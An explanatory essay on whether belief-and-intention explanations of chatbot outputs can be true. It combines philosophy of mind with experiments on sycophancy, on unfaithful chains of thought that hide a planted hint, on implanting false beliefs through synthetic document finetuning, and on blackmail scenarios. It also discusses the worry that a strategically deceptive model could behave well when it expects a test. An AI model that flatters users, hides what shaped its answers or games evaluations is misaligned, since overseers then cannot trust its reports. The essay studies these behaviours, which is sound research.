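# Whether belief-and-intention explanations of language model outputs can be accurate

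## What a belief-and-intention explanation claims

A belief-and-intention explanation accounts for what a system did by citing what it believed and what it wanted or intended. People routinely explain each other's behavior this way, and they now do the same with chatbots. For example, someone might say that a chatbot left out the technical details because it thought the user was a beginner and wanted to help. Researchers who study language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, use the same vocabulary when they report that a model lied or flattered a user. Philosophers disagree about whether such explanations can be accurate for a language model, and experimenters have begun to test particular ones.

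### How a language model produces text

A language model is a neural network, a very large web of simple arithmetic units. Each connection between two units has a number called a weight, and training adjusts these weights. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how such a network produces text. The network takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "To be or not to", for instance, "be" might get the highest probability. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, until the reply is complete. It usually picks at random according to these probabilities, so a token with a probability of 0.3 is picked about three times in ten, and the same question can get different answers on different runs.

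The network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, as it turns the input into probabilities. Activations change with every text, while the weights stay fixed after training. The context window is the span of text the network can take in at one time. In a chat, it holds the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any of the reply already written. A claim can therefore affect a reply through the weights, if it was in the training data, or through the context window, if someone has just typed it. What the model learned in training can conflict with what is in the context window.

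In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. It becomes good at continuing documents but remains poor at following instructions. In post-training, developers turn it into a usable assistant by training it further on examples of good conversation and on answers that people have ranked. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare the pretrained network to an author who can write many characters. In their account, post-training refines one of them, a helpful character they call the Assistant, and users mainly talk to this character. They consider it sensible to talk about the character's beliefs and goals, much as we do with a character in a story, but riskier to talk about the network's own beliefs. The "it" in "it believed" could therefore refer to the network or to the character.

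Many models also write out their reasoning, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. The network produces this reasoning token by token like any other text, and it stays in the context window, where it can influence the answer. It reads like a record of what led to the answer, but it can omit something that mattered. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong option. They found 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of that wrong answer by at least ten percentage points. For each question, they found a chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer and never mentioned the hint.

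### Belief, desire and intention

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining behaviour by beliefs, desires and intentions. To believe something is roughly to take it to be the case, which is the standard sense among philosophers according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Belief in this sense implies neither faith nor doubt, and people can believe something without thinking about it. For example, most people believe at every moment that they have a head. A desire is a state of wanting something, such as a drink of water or news of an old friend (both examples are from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire*, 2009). Unlike a desire, an intention involves commitment to a course of action. Someone can want to stay at a party and still intend to go home.

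Beliefs and desires explain actions in pairs. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science has the example of a woman who walks to the fridge because she thinks there is beer in it and wants one. Take away the belief or the desire and the walk becomes puzzling again. The general principle is that if someone desires an outcome and believes that a certain action will bring it about, then, all else equal, they will do it. Applied to a chatbot, the explanation has the form:

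*It believed B and wanted D, so it did A.*

This claim contains two attributions, statements that the system has a particular belief, desire or intention, and either could be false. The word "so" adds the claim that the belief and desire led to the action. Suppose the woman does believe there is beer in the fridge, and does want one, but gets up because she has noticed that the fridge door is open. Both attributions are true, but the explanation is wrong. Her belief about the beer would have made her walk look reasonable, but it was not the operative belief, the one that made a difference to what she did. The operative belief may also differ from the stated belief, the one she would give if someone asked. A language model's stated belief is what appears in its answer or written reasoning, and the example of the professor's hint shows how poorly this can reflect what caused the output.

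Philosophers disagree about how much a belief-and-intention explanation commits its user to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997), some take everyday talk of beliefs to refer to inner causes of behaviour, while others take it to be a useful way of predicting behaviour that doesn't commit the speaker to such causes.

### One reply, three explanations

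Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia, and it correctly answers Canberra. The user insists that it is Sydney, and the chatbot replies that the user is right and the capital is Sydney. In a fresh conversation where nobody disputes its answer, the same chatbot almost always says Canberra. Why did it agree with the user?

1. Sincere error. By the time of its second reply the chatbot believed that Sydney is the capital, and it wanted to give the right answer, so it said Sydney.
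2. People-pleasing. The chatbot believed all along that the capital is Canberra. It also believed that agreement would please the user, and it intended to please, so it said Sydney.
3. Likely text. Agreement is a likely continuation after a user insists, given the training the network has had. The network produced that continuation, and no belief or aim came into it.

The exchange is invented, but researchers study exchanges like it as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them to excess. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) defines factual sycophancy as a shift from correcting a user's false claim to accepting it. The experimenters produced this shift much as the imagined user does, by pushing back on the model's correction, in their case with one of ten stock phrases. Because a sycophant is somebody who wants to please, anyone who calls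 the reply sycophantic has partly accepted the people-pleasing explanation before testing it.

The reply alone gives no reason to prefer any of the three explanations. A chatbot would say that the capital is Sydney if it sincerely believed this, if it were trying to please, or if it were merely continuing the text in a likely way. Asking the chatbot whether it meant what it said does not help much, because its answer could also be an attempt to please or a likely continuation of the text.

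The chatbot gets the capital right in fresh conversations, but its wrong answer could still be sincere, because a conversation might change what the model believes. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) analyses only questions that the model answers correctly when the prompt is neutral, which is a sensible way to exclude plain ignorance but does not exclude sincere error. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) describe a case that they interpret as a change of belief. They told Google's Gemini, in its opening instructions, that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. This did not happen when they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, and Gemini dropped more far-fetched roles almost at once when told that it could stop roleplaying. They conclude that the plain instruction seems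 to have changed the model's belief about its own identity. If so, a false statement that contradicts what a model says elsewhere may still be honest.

Everyone agrees that the network computed probabilities for tokens, including people who think it also had beliefs. The likely-text explanation differs in denying that the network had beliefs, and that denial needs its own argument. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that, because pretraining rewards predicting tokens, a model does nothing else. The inference confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does, and it ignores post-training.

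### Four kinds of intervention

The three explanations agree about the reply the chatbot gave, but they can disagree about the replies it would have given in other circumstances. With a language model, an experimenter can often test what those replies would be by using interventions. An intervention is a deliberate change to one factor, keeping the rest fixed as far as possible, to see whether the output changes.

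The easiest intervention is to edit the prompt. If the chatbot agreed in order to please the user, it has no reason to agree once the user cannot see the answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested this on four models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* They put a user's false claim into a factual question and told the model either that the user would see its answer or that only an independent grader would. The false claim pulled the answers towards the error by a similar amount in both cases. This is evidence against the simplest form of people-pleasing, though it is weaker than it could be because they also told the models in both conditions that only factual correctness would count, which may have reduced any wish to please. The result also doesn't favour the explanation that the model sincerely believed the error over the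 explanation that it produced likely text, because a bare habit of agreeing, left over from training that rewarded agreement, would also continue without an audience.

A second method is to resample an edited transcript. The experimenter removes or replaces a chosen sentence and has the model rewrite everything after it many times. If the chatbot's reasoning about Australia had included the sentence "The user is certain, so I should agree", the experimenter could remove it and count how often the chatbot still agrees. Macar and colleagues used a version of this on their professor's hint. They moved the opening sentences of the hinted reasoning into a prompt that had no hint and let the model continue 100 times from each point. The hinted answer became more common as they carried over more of the reasoning, usually gradually. Because a model may write a deleted idea again later, they also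 repeated deletions until the idea stopped reappearing. In scenarios where a model could resort to blackmail, sentences that the experimenters wrote by hand had less effect than sentences that the model could plausibly have produced at that point, so an edit may change nothing only because it was poorly made.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to make a model believe false claims through further training, which changes its weights. One such claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the real figure is 350°F. They trained the model on 40,000 invented documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages, a technique they call synthetic document finetuning. They also tried asserting the claim in the prompt. Prompted models used the false fact in related tasks but often gave it up when challenged, whereas the trained models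 mostly kept it unless it contradicted basic knowledge of the world. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports an attempt to make prompted beliefs as durable as trained ones without separate training for each fact. A single training run teaches the model to accept whatever false claim the prompt marks as a fact. The result comes close to separate training on some tests and falls short on others. The difference between prompting and training matters for the Sydney case because the user's insistence is only text in the context window, and the model might easily give up a belief produced that way when challenged.

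The most direct method is to change the activations while the network is running. Researchers often begin with a probe, a small classifier trained to read some property from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but to find out whether the network uses it, researchers have to alter the activations and watch the output. Millière and Buckner cite a grammatical example in which experimenters erased the information about whether a subject was singular or plural, and the model got worse at choosing the matching verb. Marks and colleagues cite a case in which interpretability researchers found an activation pattern that is strong on text where people behave sycophantically. When the researchers injected this pattern into the network, the Assistant became sycophantic as well.

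### Why it matters which explanation is right

Some of the most serious claims about a chatbot's output, such as the claim that it lied, are claims about belief and intention. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the traditional definition, on which a person lies when they tell someone something they believe to be false, intending that person to believe it. A false statement made in good faith is therefore not a lie. On the sincere-error explanation, the chatbot made a mistake about Australia but did not lie. If a mistake requires a false belief, then on the likely-text explanation it did not make a mistake either.

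People-pleasing is harder to classify. The chatbot said something it believed to be false, which meets one condition for lying, but it is unclear whether it intended the user to believe it, since the user already did. Perhaps it only wanted to smooth things over, like a servant who tells an unwelcome caller that Madam is not at home and does not expect the caller to take it literally. The encyclopedia does not count that as a lie. Or perhaps it wanted the user to stay confident and content, in which case the reply resembles the white lie of a husband who praises an ugly dress. The explanation "it knew better and wanted to please" does not settle whether the chatbot lied, because it leaves open exactly what the chatbot intended.

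Strategic deception also calls for a different remedy from conditioned behaviour that only looks similar. Smith and colleagues make this distinction, using "strategic deception" only for systematic attempts to cause false beliefs to achieve some outcome. A dog, by contrast, may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before, without considering what its owner will believe. Smith and colleagues argue that developers can measure sycophancy from behaviour alone and can probably reduce it with ordinary changes to post-training. The same measurements could miss strategic deception, because a model that deceives strategically and understands its situation might behave well whenever it expects a test.

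A developer can also make the milder mistake of treating sincere error as flattery. Shapira and colleagues found that Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. But when the suggestion came from a source that the prompt described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook, Opus 5 adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5, even though the suggestion was right on half of the questions. Within a single model, instructions against sycophancy likewise reduced both deference to the user and acceptance of reliable sources. If the chatbot agreed about Sydney because it gives too much weight to whatever it reads, training it to resist users' suggestions may also make it less likely to accept a correction from an atlas.

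## Whether such explanations can be true or false at all

People who call a belief-and-intention explanation accurate can mean four different things:

- It is true: the system has the belief and the desire that the explanation cites.
- It is causally faithful: the factor it cites made the difference to the output.
- It is predictively successful: people who rely on it correctly predict what the system does in other circumstances.
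- It is convincing: people who hear it accept it.

A wholly correct explanation is both true and causally faithful, because the "so" in "it believed B and wanted D, so it did A" means that the belief and desire caused the action. An explanation can meet either condition without the other. Suppose a chatbot believes that the user is a beginner, but leaves out the technical details only because the developer told it to keep every answer under fifty words. The belief is real, but it didn't cause the omission. Conversely, someone might say that a thermostat turned on the heating because it believed the room was cold. The sensor reading did turn on the heating, but few people would call it a belief. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) grants that a thermostat may have no beliefs in the ordinary sense, but holds that it plausibly represents the current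 temperature and has a goal.

An explanation can also predict well without being true. A chatbot is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, quote a warning that a model could achieve this just by imitating a calibrated person. "It is 80% confident" would then predict well how often the model is right, even if the model had no confidence of its own. A true explanation, meanwhile, may predict very little. Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, mentions the point that a man may boast from vanity just once. Someone who explained that boast by his vanity would be right, but would be mistaken if they expected him to boast again.

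The best-known case of a convincing belief-and-intention explanation involves ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote as a parody of a psychotherapist. ELIZA followed a short list of rules, repeating what users typed and asking stock questions such as "how does that make you feel?" Mallory's *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023) retells how Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. It is easy to accept that ELIZA asked its questions because it wanted to know how she felt, even though it was only following its rules.

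### Having a reason and acting on it

Philosophers of action have long discussed the gap between truth and causal faithfulness. In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), Davidson asks how a reason explains an action. A "primary reason", in his terms, is a favourable attitude towards some kind of action, together with the belief that a particular action is of that kind. A primary reason always justifies the action in a weak sense, because it shows that the agent saw something in favour of it. But a person can have a reason for an action, and perform the action, without acting for that reason.

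Davidson borrows the example of a driver who approaches a turn, knows that he ought to signal, knows that raising his arm is a way to signal, and raises his arm. He had a reason to raise it, but this does not show that he raised it for that reason, since he might have been waving to a friend. Davidson concludes that the primary reason for an action is its cause, so the "because" in such an explanation is causal. His opponents thought that a reason explains an action by placing it in a wider pattern of rules, goals and circumstances. Davidson replies that the pattern contains both the reason and the action, so pointing to the pattern does not show how the reason explains the action.

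The paper made the causal view dominant, according to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, but did not end the dispute. *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* argues that a causal theorist can explain why someone acted on one reason rather than another only by saying that some reasons move people more strongly, and that opponents of the causal view can say this too. Both sides accept that having a reason is different from acting on it, and scoring explanations depends only on that distinction. If the chatbot that agreed about Sydney wanted to please the user and believed that agreeing would do so, it had a reason to agree, but it may not have agreed for that reason.

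Davidson also points out that a reason explains an action only under some descriptions. A man flips a switch to turn on the light and unknowingly alerts a prowler. This is a single action, but his wish for light explains why he flipped the switch and not why he alerted the prowler. Likewise, in a single reply, the chatbot agreed with the user and said something false about Australia. A wish to please could explain why it agreed without showing that it had any reason to misinform the user.

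### Literal claims that are sometimes true

Whether an explanation can be true depends on what people claim when they attribute a belief to a chatbot. On the simplest view, they mean the same thing as when they attribute one to a person, and they are sometimes right. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) uses "inflationists" for people who think at least some such attributions are warranted, and "deflationists" for people who think all of them are misplaced.

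One inflationist argument is that models know things and therefore have beliefs. Models can correctly name the capital of France, so it is natural to say that they know it, and knowledge is a kind of belief, one that is true and well supported. *Are language models rational?* (2024) calls this the easiest way to argue that models have beliefs. It is unlikely to persuade a doubter, who will say that a model knows the capital only as an atlas does, and the paper concedes that carrying information is not enough for belief. Cappelen and Dever, whose argument Millière and Buckner summarise, start from acts instead. We reliably recognise when somebody answers a question, and we say literally that chatbots do. Since answering presupposes beliefs and intentions, they argue, whatever justifies us in saying that a chatbot answers also justifies us in attributing beliefs and intentions to it. A deflationist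 can reply that chatbots "answer" only in a thinner sense that presupposes neither.

Other inflationists rely on a theory of what belief is. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers theories that define belief by behaviour, or by how well attributing beliefs explains behaviour, and concludes that all the viable ones imply that language agents have beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Levinstein require both inner representations and dispositions to act, and they consider the data on models suggestive but not decisive.

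Researchers often attribute credences, or degrees of confidence, to language models when testing them. Keeling and Street separate three easily confused questions about these attributions: what they mean, whether they are plausible, and whether anyone can check them.

Keeling and Street's semantic thesis is that researchers who attribute confidence to language models generally mean what they say, and so make claims that are true or false. The researchers support these claims with measurements, which suggests that they take themselves to be describing something. They can't just be describing next-token probabilities, because they attribute confidence about things other than which token comes next. Keeling and Street also argue that the researchers aren't just describing useful numbers extracted from a model, whatever lies behind them. The same researchers want honest models and worry about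 a model that merely imitates a calibrated person, and someone who cared only about useful numbers would have no reason to worry about that. This is a good argument about what the researchers mean, but their claims could still be false.

The metaphysical thesis is that models plausibly have degrees of confidence, although Keeling and Street found the evidence inconclusive in 2024. A model that navigates a simulated space by text commands and then describes it may have degrees of confidence about the space, or it may be exploiting statistical patterns in language. Probes that read a model's activations can distinguish true statements from false ones better than chance, but this too has other explanations. For example, a probe would succeed if the model had desires whose strength happened to correlate with the truth.

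According to the epistemic thesis, the usual ways of measuring a model's confidence may not work even if it has some. One method is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. The count depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours likely tokens. A token with score *x* has a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power *x*/*T*, where *T* is the temperature. Suppose "Canberra" and "Sydney" are the only serious candidates, and "Canberra" scores one point higher. The model answers "Canberra" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. Its weights are the same in each case, so any belief stored in them has not changed. Keeling and Street think researchers can avoid this distortion by sampling from all tokens at the temperature used in training, which is usually 1. But they know of no mechanism that would make even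 those frequencies reflect the model's confidence.

Another way to measure a model's confidence is to use the probability it gives to the word "Yes". Suppose someone asks whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.50, "Sure" 0.10, "No" 0.20, "Probably" 0.12 and the irrelevant word "triangle" 0.08. If we count only "Yes", the model is 50% confident. If we add "Sure", which means the same, it is 60% confident. To exclude "triangle", we can divide by the total for all affirmations and denials, which gives 0.60/0.80, or 75%. However, this also excludes "Probably", which expresses a view, and there is no obvious way to combine a 12% chance of "Probably" with a 50% chance of "Yes". Rewording the question can change the numbers again. "The chatbot was fairly sure that it was Canberra" may therefore be a true or false claim that nobody yet knows how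 to check.

### Literal claims that are always false

On an error theory, models have no beliefs or intentions, so every explanation that literally attributes them is false, however well it fits the conversation. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue for a narrower claim that would still make many explanations false. "A bat is stuck in the window" can be about an animal or a piece of sporting equipment, depending on what the speaker intended. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that all words need such intentions to have a meaning, and that what models write is meaningless because models cannot have the right ones. If they are right about the intentions, no chatbot has ever lied or said something in order to tell anyone anything. An error theory about all beliefs and aims would need a further argument, because theirs leaves open whether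 models have implicit beliefs and intentions. They say that if models have any, these concern tokens and which of them to predict.

The intentions they have in mind need not be conscious or explicit. A speaker implicitly intends to communicate something if her thought of it explains what she says. They give several reasons why nothing in a network could play this role.

They first argue that the program loses information about which units carry meaning, because it cuts text into tokens based on how often strings of characters occur. But speech does not come divided into meaningful units either, and listeners still work them out, so information missing at the input can be recovered later. They also say that the network encodes "bat" as the same vector (a list of numbers) whether it means the animal or the equipment, but this is true only at the start. As Millière and Buckner explain, each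 layer of the network updates a token's vector using the surrounding text, so "bat" can end up with quite different vectors in sentences about caves and about cricket.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's next reason is that models learn only to predict tokens. Millière and Buckner report Mollo and Millière's reply that post-training favours internal states that help produce outputs meeting standards such as factual accuracy, and that this may give those states the function of representing the world. Finally, Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a model's tokens are each chosen at random, whereas a human speaker chooses among different ways of expressing the same thought. But randomness at the last step does not rule out a plan that makes some continuations much more likely than others. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, discuss a study by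 Williams of internal states that resemble intentions. Some of these states concern text at least ten tokens ahead, and in one example the model is working towards the rhyme at the end of a couplet. Williams doubts that such states involve real commitment, because an alternative rhyme keeps influencing the text. Friedman and Duede answer that people also keep a plan B open while they carry out plan A.

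The rhyme counts against the idea that a network can aim only at the next token. It does not show that a model can intend to communicate, since planning to end a line with a certain word falls far short of wanting to tell someone something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye have not shown that models cannot have such intentions, because they argue mostly from how networks are built and trained, and the question depends on what a network contains after training.

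### Moves in a fiction

Mallory agrees that what chatbots write is literally meaningless, at least for the chatbots of 2023, but denies that people who talk to them must be deluded. These people may be playing a game of make-believe in which the chatbot's text is a prop, like a doll or a stage dagger. Weizenbaum thought his secretary was deluded, but on Mallory's account she could have been imagining that the program was an intelligent listener while knowing that it was not.

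People can learn facts from such a game. Someone who hears that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot imagines Italy as a boot and learns where the town is. Similarly, Mallory suggests, someone who asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso can learn that it is Ouagadougou by taking part in a pretend conversation.

Mallory's theory is about what chatbots write, and it leaves open whether their networks contain representations. Millière and Buckner describe a similar view, on which attributing beliefs and desires to a model is a useful pretence. Such attributions could still be right or wrong within the pretence. It is right to say that Sherlock Holmes lived near Regent's Park, because the real Baker Street is near it. Facts about the transcript could likewise make some stories about a chatbot wrong. But the exchange about Sydney fits both a story about an honest chatbot that changed its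 mind and one about a flatterer. Within the pretence, there is no reason to prefer either story unless the people engaged in it add a rule, such as that the story must also fit what the chatbot does in other conversations.

### Predictive tools and quasi-beliefs

For an instrumentalist, belief talk is only a tool for predicting behaviour and makes no claim to truth. Economists often treat confidence this way. If a person's choices are consistent enough, an economist can represent the person as having certain degrees of confidence and preferences, without supposing that anything in the person's head corresponds to them. Keeling and Street object that researchers want insight into a model's processing, not just a tool for prediction. The objection has little force against a user who only wants to know what the chatbot will do next.

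Instrumentalism is easy to confuse with interpretationism. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) define interpretationism roughly as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by the hypothesis that it has them and is rational. Unlike instrumentalists, interpretationists therefore think that a successful attribution is also true.

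In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers offers a way to use the interpretationist's definition of belief without accepting interpretationism. He stipulates that a system has a "quasi-belief" if its behaviour can be interpreted, by an appropriate scheme, as that of a system with the corresponding belief. He leaves open whether a quasi-belief is a belief. People who disagree about whether models have minds can then agree that a chatbot quasi-believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and go on to study what the chatbot does.

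Chalmers admits that even a system as simple as a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has quasi-beliefs. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that the prefix "quasi-" only postpones the question, because we will eventually have to decide whether a model has a belief or a quasi-belief. He adds that an instruction to play a villain can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs at once, which makes them look more like predictions tied to a context than like psychological states. The first objection is fair, but Chalmers never claimed to answer the question. Using quasi-beliefs to explain individual replies raises a further difficulty. A quasi-belief is a fact about how we can interpret a system's behaviour as a whole. To say that it led to one reply, we would also have to identify something that produced the reply.

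### Ways of shaping conduct

A parent who tells a child "you don't want to hurt your sister" may be trying to influence what the child does more than to describe the child. Friedman and Duede report a view called mindshaping, on which attributions of beliefs and desires mainly serve practical purposes like this. Through imitation, teaching and the enforcement of norms, people learn how someone with a given belief or desire ought to behave, and they tend to behave that way when others attribute it to them. This makes them easier to predict and cooperate with.

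Applied to chatbots, the idea is that we might attribute beliefs and desires to them to encourage the behaviour we want. Friedman and Duede are open to this but think it would work only if models could take part in the relevant practices, for instance by learning from instruction and internalising norms. Such an attribution could be false when someone makes it and become true as a result. This makes it harder to test, since telling a chatbot that it values accuracy may change the behaviour being tested.

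### What each position allows us to score

All of these positions allow such explanations to be assessed, but they differ about what to assess. The table applies them to the claim that the chatbot agreed about Sydney because it wanted to please the user.

| Position | What we can score | In the Sydney case |
|---|---|---|
| Literal, sometimes true | The belief, the desire and the "so", separately | Did it believe that agreeing would please, did it want to please, and is that why it agreed? |
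| Literal, always false | Only the causes that remain once we drop the belief talk | Did the user's insistence change the answer? |
| Move in a fiction | Fit with the rules of the game and the facts about the prop | Does the story of a flatterer fit the whole transcript? |
| Predictive tool | Predictions about new circumstances | Does it stop agreeing when the user cannot see the answer? |
| Quasi-belief | Whether its behaviour supports the interpretation | Across many conversations, does it behave more like a flatterer than like someone who is mistaken? |
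| Way of shaping conduct | The effect on later behaviour | Does it flatter less after someone calls it a flatterer? |

A single experiment can bear on several rows. Shapira and colleagues found that hiding the answer from the user made little difference to how far models deferred. An instrumentalist would count this as a failed prediction of the claim that the models were trying to please. Someone who takes attributions literally can treat it as evidence that the claim is false, and an error theorist can accept the result while denying that the models were ever trying to do anything. If the prediction had succeeded, an instrumentalist would have needed no further support for the claim, but someone who takes it literally would still have needed a theory of belief and desire to conclude that the chatbot really wanted to please.

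## Belief as whatever best predicts behaviour

According to one undemanding theory, a system has beliefs and desires as long as attributing them to it helps us predict what it does. The theory's best-known defender, the philosopher Daniel Dennett, distinguishes three ways of predicting a system's behaviour, which he calls stances.

From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to the system's parts, for example to predict where a thrown ball will land. From the design stance, we assume that the system will do what it is for, so we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set even if we don't know how it works. From the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent. We work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its needs and what it can perceive, and predict that it will act rationally on them. For example, we expect a thirsty animal that can see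 a pond to walk to it.

Frankish (2024) argues in *What are large language models doing?* that only the intentional stance is much use with a chatbot. Nobody can trace the physical effects of a prompt through billions of weights. From the design stance we can predict that the chatbot will reply appropriately, but not what it will reply. Frankish asked ChatGPT where the novelist Balzac was married, and it answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It went on to say that Balzac was not in Rome on his wedding day, that his bride was also in Berdychiv, and that a fan named Sally should go to Berdychiv to see where her favourite author married. Someone who attributed to ChatGPT the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv could have predicted the gist of all these answers. The method is fallible, since on another trial ChatGPT said that the wedding was in Paris.

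Dennett holds that a system really does have beliefs if its behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance, even if those beliefs are not explicitly represented anywhere inside it.

### Patterns that save description

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, answers the objection that a useful way of talking need not describe anything real. He argues that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than listing the data piece by piece, whether or not anybody has found that description. His example is a picture made of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white, starting with black, so the picture shows five black squares. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits, while sending the rule takes far fewer. If a few dots are the wrong colour, we can send the rule with a list of exceptions, which is still shorter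 than 900 bits. The saving shrinks as the exceptions multiply, and when it is gone there is no pattern left.

Describing people by their beliefs and desires takes far fewer details than describing them physically. We can easily predict that a man will duck if someone throws a brick at him, but it would be hopeless to predict this by tracing the light from the brick to his eye and the signals from his eye to his muscles. Astrologers also see elaborate patterns in events, but Dennett points out that nobody has got rich by betting on them, whereas the patterns we describe with beliefs and desires do help us predict what people will do.

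Dennett also thinks that whoever finds such a pattern has found a cause. A restaurant sign reading "Free Lunch" draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo because more passers-by in New York come to believe that lunch is free. Changing the colour of the lettering would make less difference. A follower of Dennett can use this example to defend the "so" in "it believed B and wanted D, so it did A". But the example is convincing because we can compare two crowds that differ in what they believe. To show that a chatbot's belief caused its reply, we would need a similar comparison.

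### Interpretationism and invented names

Interpretationists turn this idea into a definition. Goldstein and Lederman's test is whether the hypothesis that a system is rational and has certain beliefs and desires predicts its actions sufficiently well. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald explain that the predictions should be accurate, cover a wide range of circumstances, and be easy to derive. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground predicts nothing else, as we have no independent way of telling when an apple wants to fall. But if we say that a woman bought coffee because she wanted some, we can also predict that she won't want more after several cups and may want it again tomorrow.

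Lederman and Mahowald think that attributing beliefs to language models often meets this standard. If someone tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it will probably say that Lu teaches students and reads French. We can predict this much more easily by attributing that belief to the model than by examining its weights. If the model then invents a job for Lu at Harvard, we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. On this view, a model that contradicted itself on every question would have no beliefs.

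They have a separate argument that models have intentions, which starts from models' ability to invent names rather than from prediction. If a language model is more like a photocopier than an author, the words in its sentences could inherit their meaning from its training data, much as a photocopied biography refers to Shakespeare because the biographer's original did. But when GPT-4 was asked to pick a historical figure and describe them under a new name, it wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution and lost their life in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, although nobody in the training data used it for him. Reference is even harder to explain by inheritance when a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts, because the parts did not exist until the model drew them.

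On a standard theory, people introduce a new name by intending to use it for a particular thing. If the model had no such intention, somebody else's would have to do the work, and Lederman and Mahowald find difficulties with each candidate:

- The builders. One team might build a model to measure how probable sentences are, while another builds an identical model as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the chatbot's names referred to anything.
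- The person who wrote the prompt. A random process could have produced the same prompt, with no intention behind it.
- The reader. If it were enough that readers could learn something from the text, a frog that croaked something like "rain" before every wet day would be speaking English.

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* defends an answer based on the intentions behind a model's design. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who hold that everything models write is meaningless, would deny that "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with the milder view that most of what models write is meaningful but their invented names are not. The argument is therefore modest evidence only for intentions about what a word will stand for, which a model could have without wanting to please anybody.

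### Sixteen questions and one hidden number

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein say the crucial question is whether a model's outputs are stable enough for goals to explain them best. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested a similar question about beliefs in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They measured whether a single number for how strongly a model believes something could predict its replies to many different questions about the same case.

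They used 500 cases from each of three domains. In the first, the model read a patient's profile, and the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. The second used transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf, and the unknown was whether a particular player was one. The third used descriptions of social science experiments, and the unknown was which of two groups had the higher average result.

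They asked the model sixteen questions about each case. Three asked how likely the unknown was, and the model had to answer one with a number, one with a choice from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one with a choice among ranges of probability. The other thirteen asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these left the model to judge when screening was worthwhile. Four gave a threshold, such as screening if the probability of disease was at least 20%. Four offered a bet on the disease, and four stated how much worse it was to miss a sick patient than to screen a healthy one.

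The thresholds, bets and costs were matched, so that a model guided only by expected gains should treat them alike. Take a bet at 2:1, which wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise. If the probability of disease is *p*, the average gain is

2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1,

which is positive only when *p* is above one third. The bet is therefore worth taking in exactly the cases where a threshold of 33.3% would tell the model to screen. The same goes for a missed case that costs twice as much as a needless test. In general, odds of *r* to 1 correspond to a threshold of 1/(*r* + 1), so the other odds they used, 4, 9 and 19 to 1, correspond to 20%, 10% and 5%.

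Smolin and Wilder assume that each case has a hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief that the patient has the disease (or that the player is a werewolf, and so on). When the model states a probability, it may land above or below *z*, but on average it equals *z*. For a yes-or-no decision *a*, where 1 means yes, they use the formula

logit Pr(*a* = 1 | *z*) = α + β · logit(*z*).

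The logit of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). It is zero at 50%, positive above and negative below. The numbers α and β are specific to the question and stay the same from case to case. Smolin and Wilder estimate them from the model's answers on a training set.

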